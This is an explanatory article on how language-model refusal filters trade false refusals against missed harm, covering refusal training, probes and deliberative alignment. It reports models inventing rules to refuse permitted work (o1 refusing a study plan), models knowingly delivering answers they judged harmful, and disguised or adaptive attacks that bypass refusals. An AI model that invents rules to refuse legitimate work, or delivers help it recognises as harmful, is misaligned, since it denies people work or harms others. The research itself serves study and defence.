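# How language models decide whether to answer or withhold, and how these filters overfit their training data

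## Answering or withholding as a classification problem

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Most requests from the public are harmless, such as asking for a recipe, help with a broken spreadsheet or a summary of a lease. But for a few requests, a good answer would help someone do serious damage. A *filter* is anything that determines whether the model answers a request in full, answers in part or withholds, such as a habit the model learned in training or a second program that checks the conversation.

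If we ignore partial answers, deciding whether to answer is a classification problem in which the model sorts requests into harmful and harmless. The model can make two kinds of error: a *false refusal*, which withholds an answer the person should have had, and a *missed harm*, which gives an answer the model should have withheld. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, gives an example where either error is possible. A user writes that they are a nurse and will sometimes ask about medications and potential overdoses, but the model cannot check this. Declining would deny a real nurse information the job requires, while answering may hurt someone who is at risk and is not really a nurse.

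Anthropic counts excessive caution as a risk just as real as harm. A filter that withheld every answer would never let a harmful one through, but it would be useless. A filter's rate of harmful answers therefore means little without its rate of needless withholding, and vice versa.

### The threshold and the base rate

Many filters score how harmful a request appears and withhold an answer when the score passes a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. As long as some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, no threshold can stop every harmful request and let every harmless one through.

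Choosing a threshold means judging how bad each kind of error is, and some developers express that judgement in numbers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that look for requests to help with computer attacks. Their threshold minimises a weighted average of several error rates, with a weight of 50 for wrongly flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for wrongly flagging a harmless security question that resembles an attack. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as heavily as a missed attack because attacks are very rare.

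When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests a filter flags can be harmless, even if the filter is right about 99% of the time. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 950 harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Of the 10,940 answers it withholds, only about 9% would have been responses to harmful requests.

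Now cut the false refusal rate to 0.05% and change nothing else. The filter flags about 500 harmless requests in place of 9,990, and the harmful share of what it withholds rises to about 66%. Had the improvement gone into the catch rate instead, taking it from 95% to a perfect 100%, the share would have stayed at about 9%. In general:

share of withheld requests that are harmful = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

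Here π is the fraction of all requests that are harmful (the *base rate*), r is the fraction of harmful requests the filter catches, and f is the false refusal rate. When π is tiny, the term with f is much larger than the other.

Ignoring π is the base-rate fallacy, which was a known problem in computer security long before it came up with language models. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if an alarm caught every intrusion, its false alarm rate would have to be as low as about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

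The same arithmetic applies to detectors built for language models. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector that does respectably on the usual measure, scoring a random attack above a random non-attack about 88% of the time. But when attacks make up 2% of cases, only 7.6% of its alerts are real, or roughly twelve false alerts for each true one. The share of real alerts rises to 11.7% if all the harmless cases are ordinary and falls to 3.9% if they are all hard cases, which the detector flags more readily.

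The base rate is usually a guess, and it differs between services, so the same filter could be acceptable on one service and unusable on another. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict misconduct, uses 8% as a realistic rate of malicious queries. At that rate, about 89% of the queries flagged by the hypothetical filter, with its 1% false refusals, would be malicious.

A rate of 0.05% is realistic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early set of Anthropic's filters added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on 5,000 sampled conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the share of production traffic flagged to 0.05% with a later system. That figure includes any correct flags, so the share of traffic wrongly flagged is at most 0.05%.

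The invented example is unrealistic in one respect. False refusals fall twentyfold while the filter still catches 95% of the harm, and moving a threshold does not achieve this. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model to reason in writing about whether a text was safe before giving a verdict. At its default threshold, the model caught an average of 76.9% of unsafe texts across nine test sets and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When they tightened the threshold until it wrongly flagged no more than 1% of safe texts, it caught 13.8% of unsafe ones. To get both few false refusals and a high catch rate, a developer needs a filter that more reliably ranks harmful requests above safe ones.

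A threshold that suits one kind of traffic may not suit another. Karne (2026) notes in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that the scores of such filters are known to be poorly calibrated when the data shift, so the same score may no longer indicate the same risk. One response is to vary the threshold, as in the system that Sharma, Tapas and Patra (2026) propose in *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection*. It is stricter in medical conversations and more lenient in creative writing or for users with high trust scores.

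### Four places for the decision

The decision can be built into the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In refusal training, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, usually mixed with harmless requests paired with answers, and adjust the weights until the model produces similar replies itself. The model computes no separate score for a request; it refuses when training has made a refusal the likely reply. Developers therefore set the balance between the two errors during training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) expresses this balance as a number α between 0 and 1. The training objective gives weight α to refusing the harmful examples and 1 − α to answering the harmless ones. A larger α makes the model harder to misuse but less reliable on everything else, and developers who want a different balance have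 to train the model again.

A reasoning model can also make the decision in its *chain of thought*, the text it produces for itself before the final answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), that company's counterpart to the Claude constitution, describes a hidden chain of thought that guides the model's behaviour and that users see at most in summary. Written reasoning lets the model weigh circumstances before deciding, but it can also make the score less useful. At the 1% limit, the classifier that Chegini and colleagues trained caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it, even though reasoning improved accuracy overall. Reasoning pushed the scores towards the extremes. In one case, an untuned model initially gave a safe request a 9% chance of being unsafe, but gave it 99% by the end of its reasoning. A threshold can't separate mistakes from correct verdicts when the model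 is equally confident in both. It is a reasonable guess that a model deciding about its own reply behaves the same way, but these models were judging texts given to them.

A third option is a *probe*. While a language model processes text it computes, for each token (a word or piece of a word), long lists of numbers known as hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind, the linear probe, is one line:

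p = sigmoid(w·x + b)

The hidden state x is a list of numbers taken from one layer of the model. The list w contains one weight for each number in x, and w·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The bias b is a single number that shifts every score up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any total z to a number between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 2 becomes 0.88 and a total of −4 becomes 0.02. The result p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the request is harmful, and the system withholds an answer if p exceeds the threshold.

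Training the probe means finding the w and b that best reproduce the labels on a set of example requests. The language model does not change. A request has many tokens, so the designer must also decide how to combine them. The linear probe of Kramár and colleagues averages over all of them. Cunningham and colleagues score the conversation token by token as the reply grows, and smooth the scores during training so that one unusual token does not get the whole conversation flagged. Running a probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model has to compute its hidden states anyway.

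Finally, a separate model can read the conversation and classify it. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the cost. A separate model is not part of how the answering model decides, but it belongs in this comparison because it makes the same two errors and developers often combine it with a probe, calling the larger model only when the probe flags something suspicious or gives an uncertain result.

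### Context, and who writes it

A filter usually receives a request with *context*, which is all the other input: the earlier turns of the conversation, any purpose the person has stated, the operator's description of the setting, and documents that someone has supplied or the model has fetched. The operator is the company or person who builds a product on the model, usually by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. A question about maximum doses comes across differently in a tool for hospital staff than in a homework app.

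How much of the model's input the requester controls depends on how they access the model. In an ordinary chat app, they write their own turns, so they have complete control over the stated purpose. They also choose which documents to attach and steer the earlier conversation, though the model wrote half of it. They do not write the operator's instructions and often cannot see them.

Someone who reaches the model through its programming interface controls far more of its input. OpenAI lets developers send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including "assistant" turns that the model never produced, but they can't control the system messages that OpenAI inserts. Anthropic notes that the operator and user may be the same person, such as a developer using their own app. Anyone with this access can tell the model that it is working in a hospital, whether or not it is, which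 affects how much a stated purpose can count as evidence.

Third parties may have written web pages and the output of tools, so both companies want their models to treat any instructions in this material as information rather than as commands they must follow.

### Two kinds of overfitting

A filter that learns from examples may learn something its designers did not intend. In the simplest case, it memorises its training examples, so it does well on those requests and badly on new ones, even new ones of the same kind. Developers routinely catch this by splitting their data at random, training the filter on one part and testing it on the rest.

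A filter can also fit the *training distribution*, meaning the kinds of request, wording, length and source from which the examples came. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way, but no better than chance when the shapes were in other positions, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. Held-back data from the same source could not have revealed this, since sorting by position and sorting by shape gave the same answers on it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that the shortest rule that fits the training data may rely on a pattern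 peculiar to that data.

Geirhos and colleagues use "overfitting" only for memorising and call the star-and-moon failure a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right label in training but isn't what makes that label right. Work on language models uses the terms more loosely. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses "lexical overfitting" to describe a model reacting to a word regardless of its meaning. One of its pairs contrasts killing a Python process, a routine way to stop a program, with killing a person. If nearly every training request containing the word "kill" was refused, a model that refuses whenever it sees the word will do very well in training and equally well on held-back data, but it will also refuse the programmer's harmless request.

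Their test has 250 safe questions of this sort and 200 unsafe counterparts, so that a model cannot pass by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe questions with its original system prompt and partly refused another 21.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Those models are old, but the same mechanism still operates in newer ones. Xue and colleagues removed the harmful part from harmful training requests and tested models on what was left. Before refusal training, one of their models refused 3.6% of these harmless remainders. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and with most of the weight shifted to harmless examples (α = 0.2), it still refused 71%.

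A filter that uses a shortcut can miss harmful requests as easily as it refuses harmless ones, because a harmful request may lack the feature the filter relies on. Karne found that several types of filter, including probes on hidden states, flag requests less often when the wording is less explicit, even if the intent is the same. Changing the threshold cannot fix both errors. If a filter scores the programmer's question above a mildly worded harmful request, any threshold low enough to block the harmful request also blocks the programmer's question.

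## Refusal training: what a model learns from examples of refusals

During *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Refusal training comes later and uses harmful requests paired with refusals, which are usually stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". The training data also includes harmless requests paired with answers, because a model that saw only refusals would learn to refuse nearly everything.

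For each pair, the training program computes how likely the model is to produce the target reply, token by token, and adjusts the weights to make that reply likelier. If the request is x and the reply consists of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, training lowers

loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

Each p is the probability the model assigns to a token, given the request and the reply so far. The formula has no term for harm, so the model has to infer from the pairs when to refuse, and many rules fit the same pairs. Suppose every harmful request in the training data is a blunt question about crime. The rule "refuse blunt questions about crime" then gives as low a loss as the rule the developers intended, "refuse whatever would help someone do serious damage". But a model that learned the first rule would wrongly refuse a novelist's blunt question about burglary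 and answer a harmful request phrased indirectly.

### Harmless requests with alarming words

Tests for false refusals largely begin with XSTest. When Röttger and colleagues built it in 2023, most safety tests counted only harmful answers. They wrote 25 harmless questions for each of ten types, including words with two meanings (where to buy a can of coke), figures of speech, violent verbs with harmless objects (gutting a fish), video games, definitions and historical events. They then wrote harmful counterparts by changing as few words as possible.

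Llama 2's refusals depended heavily on the type of question. With its original system prompt, it fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that a setting such as a game or a sport made harmless, and partly refused the other one. It refused only three of the 25 about public information on well-known people and institutions. Removing the system prompt cut full refusals across the whole test from 38% to 14%, with no change to the weights. A small model from the French company Mistral refused too few harmful questions. It fully refused only 23.5% of them, along with 0.8% of the harmless ones. A safety prompt raised these figures to 87.5% and 9.6%.

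Llama 2 partially refused some harmless requests. When asked about killing time at an airport, it declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested ways to pass the time. The model could evidently work out the harmless meaning, but the word "killing" still triggered a refusal.

Röttger and colleagues inferred "lexical overfitting" from replies like these but could not check this against Llama 2's training data, which Meta had not published. They also warn that XSTest can reveal a weakness, but passing it is little evidence that a model has none, because each question is one short English sentence.

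### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues did the training themselves, so they could examine the training data. They argue that the loss teaches the model to associate refusal with the whole request, including its harmless parts. One of their examples is a request for help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as customers. The phrases "Can you help me", "create a video" and "endorse my product" are harmless, but in this example they are followed by a refusal. They call such phrases *refusal triggers*.

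Researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request and rewrite the request around those events alone. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o answered it. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely.

They then tested how close a harmless request must be to the training data for the model to refuse it. They had GPT-4o rewrite each trigger at three distances: a paraphrase, a version with one element dropped, and a version with any number of elements dropped. The model they tested was a version of Llama 3 that refused almost nothing before training. After refusal training with most of the weight on harmless examples, it refused 70.6% of the paraphrases, close to the 71% for the original triggers. It refused 64.3% of the versions with one element dropped and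 45.4% of the loosest versions.

The paraphrases barely changed the refusals, so "lexical" is too narrow a term for this overfitting. The model had learned to refuse the subject matter of its harmful examples, regardless of wording.

Xue and colleagues also compared requests by the cosine similarity of their hidden states, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. They averaged this similarity over the model's later layers at the last token of each request. The everyday requests that a refusal-trained Llama 2 rejected were more similar to their nearest triggers than the ones it answered were. This is only a correlation, but it fits the rewriting experiment.

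Their remedy is to train on harmless requests built from the triggers, so that the model sees the same subject matter with an answer attached. They compared 248 of these with about 22,000 generic harmless requests from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The results for the Llama 3 variant, in per cent, were:

| | Before refusal training | Generic harmless requests | Trigger-based requests |
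|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| School maths problems refused | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Database questions refused | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Hard, alarming-looking harmless requests refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The trigger-based requests produced far fewer false refusals but somewhat more missed harm. The table probably overstates the gain, because the generic column is unlikely to reflect normal practice. A model that has just trained on 22,000 answered requests should not refuse nearly every school maths problem, and when Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, the same generic data produced no refusals on maths.

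A comparison within their own data is more convincing. When they built the harmless examples from looser rewrites of the triggers, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6% and then 60.3%, while harmful answers fell from 8.0% to around 4%. Harmless examples prevent the most false refusals when they closely resemble the harmful ones, but they also let through some additional harmful answers.

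### How the refusal begins

The replies in the training data matter as well as the requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal into a *statement*, the stock phrase that declines, and a *rationale*, which explains what is wrong with the request. They trained four open models on each version of a dataset that combined 256 harmful requests with 1,024 ordinary instructions and their answers. Only the replies to the harmful requests differed between versions.

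Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions after training on replies that stated a refusal and then gave a rationale. It answered 60% when the refusal statement came at the end of the reply, and 71% when the replies contained only the rationale. It answered 80% after training on rationales that named the act, such as counterfeiting money, compared with 66% for rationales that used the phrase "this kind of behavior".

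None of this made the model much more likely to help with plainly harmful requests. On one standard set, it answered 2% of requests with or without the statement. On another, dropping the statement raised the rate from 2% to 6%. The rationales that named the act had a larger effect on Mistral's model, which went from answering none of the second set to answering 8%.

Kim and Kim found that a fixed opening can make a model answer fewer questions even when it isn't an apology. When they put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, the share of XSTest questions that Llama answered fell from 71% to 44%. With fifteen differently worded refusal statements, the share was 55%, higher than with a single fixed one. A plausible explanation is that a fixed opening lets the model choose its first few tokens by recognising the general type of request, for which crude cues are enough, whereas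 a rationale has to be about the particular request from its first words.

Kim and Kim found some evidence for this by blanking out the words of a request one at a time and measuring how much each change affected the model's uncertainty about its first token. For the model trained only on rationales, they judged the influential words to be meaningful ones in 78 of 79 XSTest questions. For the model trained on statements as well, they judged this to be true of seven questions, and found that the alarming word dominated in 48.

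In another experiment, the researchers attached the statement only to training requests containing a chosen word, then tested the model on 50 harmless questions containing that word. Compliance fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot" but only from 82% to 76%, or three questions, for "kill". For "money" it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the statement was attached to requests with other words. Models do learn to associate refusals with single words, but the effect is modest.

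A rationale cut to one sentence, about as long as the statement, kept most of the benefit, so length doesn't explain the main result. The pattern also held for models from 2 to 72 billion parameters. But training on rationales alone did little to reduce how many harmful requests the model answered. Across four tests that included disguised harmful requests, Llama answered 20% of the harmful requests after training on rationales alone and 21% after training on both parts.

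### Reasoning as a remedy for missed harm

In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) focused on harmful requests that models fail to refuse. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 30,000 harmless ones paired with answers. They tested the models on plainly worded harmful requests and on four out-of-distribution sets that disguised similar requests through phrasing or setting. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the smaller model answered unsafely. In the middle column, a request counts only if all 64 sampled answers were unsafe.

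| Requests | Refusal training | Refusal training, 64 samples | Reasoning with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Disguised, set A | 45.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Disguised, set B | 58.0 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Disguised, set C | 50.0 | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| Disguised, set D | 92.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 |

The refusal-trained model handles plainly worded harmful requests almost perfectly but does much worse when they are rephrased. The larger model did no better overall, giving unsafe answers to between 40% and 94.5% of the disguised requests. Training on more data of the same kind, with harmful examples increased from 800 to 5,000 and harmless examples increased as well, improved the smaller model on plain requests but made it worse on three of the four disguised sets.

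Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shortcuts, and they support this with a picture of the hidden states. Plain harmful requests formed a cluster well apart from harmless ones, while disguised requests were mixed in with the harmless. They connect this to a result from the theory of learning under changed conditions:

test error ≤ training error + d + λ

Here d measures how far apart the training and test requests lie in the model's hidden states, and λ is the error that no training of this model could remove. Refusal training makes the first term small but leaves d large. The formula gives only an upper limit on error, so the model could make few errors even when d is large. A two-dimensional plot of hidden states can also miss distinctions that exist in other directions. The evidence is therefore consistent with the model having learned a shortcut, but it doesn't identify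 one.

Their more ambitious claim is that the models already have the knowledge to refuse but fail to use it. Their evidence is in the middle column, for which they sampled 64 answers instead of taking the model's single most likely one, and counted an attack as failed if at least one answer was safe. Attack success rates fell steeply, which they interpret as a sign of latent safety knowledge.

That reading is too generous, because random refusals can also produce a low attack success rate. If each answer is safe with probability q, independently of the others, an attack succeeds with probability (1 − q)^N after N samples, which approaches zero as N grows for any q above zero. A model that ignored the request and refused at random one time in twenty would have an attack success rate of 0.95^64, or about 3.8%, which is lower than the real model's rate on every disguised set. The judge also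 marks off-topic answers as safe. Refusals would show knowledge only if they were more common for disguised harmful requests than for similar harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to reason before it replies. They gave GPT-4o each harmful request with guidelines to reason in steps, reflect on them, score their safety from 0 to 1 and base the final answer on the lowest score. Other models then discarded any output that did not follow the guidelines or failed to refuse. They trained the model on the remaining outputs, with the guidelines removed from the input, so that it would reason this way without being prompted to. OpenAI's deliberative alignment also trains models to reason about safety, but using a written policy for handling each category of request.

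Averaged over the four disguised sets, unsafe answers fell from 61% to 16% for the smaller model and from 69% to 15% for the larger. The rates stayed high on set D, at 44% and 38%. Guidelines that also covered the user's intent and the model's role lowered the smaller model's rate on set D to 30%.

Two methods that train hidden states directly, RR and LAT, had failure rates of 4% and 2% on the hardest set, compared with 26% for the reasoning model. All three started from the same Llama 3 model. But LAT also made the model refuse more harmless questions. It answered 80% of those in XSTest, while the reasoning model answered 92% and the original Llama 3 model 95%. RR answered 99%, but its training data included XSTest.

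An automated attack that adapts to the model's replies still succeeded on 68% of tasks against the smaller reasoning model and 58% against the larger one. Adding one guideline when the models were run cut these rates to 14% and 4%. Wang and colleagues wrote that guideline after examining the successful attacks, so the lower rates are weak evidence of how well it would work against a new attack.

### Whether the model lacks the concept of harm

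A model that refuses a plain request but answers a disguised one may not recognise the disguised request as harmful. Or it may be able to recognise the harm without that affecting its reply. Refusal rates alone don't show which explanation is correct, because they measure only the reply.

An intermediate version of Wang and colleagues' method shows most clearly that a model can judge an answer unsafe and still give it. The guidelines behind this version called for scoring each stretch of reasoning and changing course when a score was low, but left out the final step of revising the answer to fit the scores. In one case, the model described its draft as extremely harmful, gave it a safety score of 0.0, and then delivered it. On one set of disguised requests, reasoning alone produced 30% unsafe answers, barely better than the 31.5% for refusal training. Adding reflection and scores lowered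 the rate to 11%, and adding the final revision step lowered it to 4.5%.

Other researchers have tested understanding separately from refusal. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) gave open models harmful requests rewritten in ways that they seldom refuse. The models were about twice as likely to refuse a request when they could identify its meaning, but they still didn't refuse 82% of the requests they could identify. When rewriting stopped a model from refusing, it usually produced off-topic text rather than harmful help, so a low refusal rate can exaggerate the danger. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports a similar gap in assistants that handle images as well as text, which refused 50.2% of the harmful requests they understood and 24.4% of the rest. Asked about secretly recording someone, a Gemini model correctly described the harm and helped anyway, while a Baichuan model refused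 but couldn't say what was harmful.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed the open model OLMo-3 through training. The hidden-state patterns that distinguish moral from neutral text formed during pretraining and changed little in later training. The pattern that drives refusal was mostly new, with a similarity of only 0.155 to the closest earlier pattern. Deleting it cut refusals from 25% to zero but left the model's moral judgements almost unchanged. In OLMo-3, refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm and not on most of the other moral content. This causal test used 42 pairs of requests, and refusal in Llama drew on moral content more broadly.

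Making a model work out what a request means before replying should restore refusals if the concept is present but disconnected from refusal, but not if the concept is missing. Wang and colleagues' results fit the first possibility, but they trained on reasoning written by GPT-4o, which may have supplied knowledge the smaller model lacked. When a weaker model wrote the reasoning, the trained model gave unsafe answers to 18% of plain harmful requests, a higher rate than with ordinary refusal training. Bin Safi's test avoids this problem because it involves no retraining. Asking models to restate the request plainly and then answer their own restatement increased refusals in 11 of 15 combinations of model and rewriting, and helped most where the restatements were accurate.

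So a model's failure to refuse a harmful request in new phrasing is poor evidence that it lacks the concept of harm. In many cases the model can recognise the harm when prompted to check for it, but refusal training on plain requests never taught it to check. Developers could try using a probe to detect the concept in the model's hidden states instead of relying on its reply, but a probe also learns from examples and can pick up shortcuts.

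## Deliberative alignment: reasoning over a written policy before answering

Refusal training leaves a model to infer its developers' rules from examples. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a method that teaches the model the rules directly. Its paper, *Deliberative alignment* (2024), attributes many failures of earlier safety training to models having to answer at once, without time to think through borderline requests, and never seeing the standard behind their labelled examples.

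Deliberative alignment takes a written policy that covers each category of sensitive request and trains it into the model's weights. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes two problems with putting the full policy at the start of every conversation instead: the input becomes long and slow to process, and the model may still miss the relevant instruction.

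### How the training works

OpenAI began with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, with no safety data. For each request in a collection sorted by safety category, it put the policy for that category in the system prompt, so that the model could find the rule that applied and reason about it. The model then wrote a chain of thought and an answer. A *judge* model that also had access to the policy scored the results, and OpenAI discarded the poor ones. It also deleted the policy from every example, leaving only the request, the reasoning and the answer.

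OpenAI then fine-tuned the model on these examples. If x is the request, c the chain of thought and y the answer, training lowers

loss = −log p(c | x) − log p(y | x, c)

The policy was part of the input when the model generated c, but it doesn't appear in this formula. The model therefore has to learn to produce reasoning about a rule that is no longer in its input, which it can do only if its weights store the rule and roughly when it applies. In ordinary refusal training, the loss covers only the reply, and a stock apology contains almost no information about which rule a request broke.

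The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers more requests, a judge with access to the policy scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the paper behind the announcement, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) report that the model learns most of the basics during fine-tuning and that reinforcement learning refines its reasoning. No person writes or labels any of the answers. Earlier methods, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, also started from written principles, but they used the principles only to produce training labels.

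A model trained this way can apply a rule to a request that looks nothing like the refused ones in its training data. In an example published by OpenAI, a user asks for untraceable ways to take payments for an adult website and disguises the question. The company's o1 model deciphers the question and reasons that running such a site may be legal. But the user has also said they want to hide from the police, so the model recalls its policy on helping with wrongdoing and refuses. A refusal-trained model cannot reason like this before answering, because the first words of its reply already commit it to helping or declining.

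Guan and colleagues hoped this training would make models "right for the right reasons". That is a stronger claim than saying the models refuse the right requests, and it needs different evidence.

### OpenAI's results

In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) compared the model with GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. The table shows the system card's scores converted into error rates, in per cent.

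| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered unsafely: standard set | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful requests answered unsafely: difficult set | 28.7 | 8 |
| Harmful requests answered unsafely: toxic real conversations | 5.5 | 2 |
| Harmful requests answered unsafely: text with images | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless requests refused: standard set | 9 | 7 |
| Harmless requests refused: XSTest | 7.6 | 6 |
| Harmless requests refused: text with images | 52 | 4 |

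On text requests, o1 improved on both kinds of error, as OpenAI says, but much more on one than the other. Missed harm on the difficult set fell by more than two-thirds, while the gain on XSTest was about four questions out of 250. An earlier preview version of o1 had refused only 2.4% of the XSTest questions. On requests that included images, false refusals fell steeply but missed harm rose from 1% to 4%, so o1 did not improve on both.

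It is also hard to say how much of the change came from the policy training, because the two models differ in many ways besides their safety method, and o1 also inherited OpenAI's earlier refusal training. The figures are from 2024 and describe a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, so they show what the method achieved when it was new but are weak evidence about current models.

OpenAI also reports strong generalisation to out-of-distribution requests, but its announcement gives no figure. Wang and colleagues' guideline-based reasoning cut unsafe answers to disguised requests by about three-quarters, which makes the claim plausible. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* suggests one limit. It describes a small experiment that taught policy-based reasoning to a model with 1.5 billion parameters in several languages. To carry the safety training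 across languages, the chain of thought had to be translated as well as the requests.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy and safety, noted in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the attacks in OpenAI's tests had been designed for models that did not reason, and he expected new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself. He thought the method worked well for getting a model to follow a content policy, but his larger objection was that a model trained this way can only be as good as the policy it is given.

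A model trained to reason over a policy can also invent one, an error that a model without a policy could hardly make. OpenAI ran an automated monitor for deception over about 102,000 chains of thought from the o1 preview. In 91 of them (0.09%), the model invented a policy and left something out of its answer to comply with it. In one example, a user wanted a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. The model reasoned that universities object to AI-written applications, concluded that helping would be cheating, and refused.

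Deleting the policy from the training examples naturally creates this risk, because the model has to recall the rules from memory, and its reasoning can be just as orderly when it misremembers one. The true rate could be higher than 0.09%, because the monitor checked for deception, not false refusals.

### Copying the reasoning into smaller models

OpenAI's model generated its own training examples. Developers of smaller models usually have a stronger model, the *teacher*, generate the reasoning, then train a weaker one, the *student*, to reproduce it. They also need a policy for the teacher to reason about. *STAR-1* (2025) based its policies for eight categories of harm on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and gave a reasoning model 41,000 requests to answer with these policies attached.

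Pathmanathan and Huang used this collection to test seven teachers and six students, which had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer students. Small teachers did more damage to their students' general ability. The 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on tests of maths and general knowledge when the smallest teacher, with 1.5 billion parameters, taught it.

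Copying the reasoning did help against an automated attack that adapts to the model's replies. Training reduced the attack's success rate from 68% of tasks to 18% for a 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 88% to 68% for a 1-billion-parameter model. Copying refusals without the reasoning can make models less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, reports this result for three open models trained on the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini.

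The students did not always respond to the same request in the same way. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request and found that more than half were safe for a significant fraction of the requests a student had failed on a single try. This is better evidence of usable safety knowledge than the test by Wang and colleagues that counted a single safe answer among 64, because occasional random refusals would almost never account for most of eight answers.

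For a filter, though, the instability is itself a fault. If a model answers a harmful request safely 60% of the time, someone who asks three times will get at least one unsafe answer with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

Pathmanathan and Huang looked for the source of the unsafe answers by comparing each student with its *base model*, the same model before safety training. The two models' token predictions differed less on unsafe answers than on safe ones. The pattern was clearer in the hidden states. At the last token, the student's hidden state had a higher cosine similarity to the base model's for unsafe answers than for safe ones. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the student retains unsafe behaviour from the base model despite learning new reasoning.

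They then used this to choose answers. The student generates eight answers, and the system keeps the one whose hidden state is least like the base model's. This reduced the attack success rate by 28.2%, 31.3% and 35.4% on three public test sets, averaged over all the pairings of teacher and student. After further reinforcement learning, the reductions were 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%. These are relative reductions, so a reduction of 31.3% would take an attack success rate of 50% to about 34%.

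Choosing at random made almost no difference, as expected, but choosing the answer the student model was most confident in raised the success rate of attacks by 46% to 87%. The student's confidence was therefore a bad guide to whether its answer was safe.

A simple preference for refusals could also explain much of this. Safety training added refusals with policy reasoning, so they should look unlike anything the base model would write. A rule that prefers answers unlike the base model's may therefore just prefer refusals. Pathmanathan and Huang found that the rule lowered scores by 7.6% on school maths and 11.4% on general knowledge, but neither test counts false refusals, which should rise if this explanation is right. The same small classifier also filtered their training data, supplied the reward and graded the tests, so some of the measured safety may be skill at satisfying that classifier.

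They found that the selection rule gained almost nothing on models with ordinary instruction training, and they suggest that the uncertainty is a by-product of teaching a model to reason. If so, written reasoning gives a model more chances both to reach the right verdict and to move away from it.

### Where in the reasoning the decision falls

A chain of thought might determine whether a model refuses, or it might only comment on a decision the model had already made when it finished reading the request. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) tested this on four open models. Each model wrote five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, then five separate answers from each chain. A grader scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full help.

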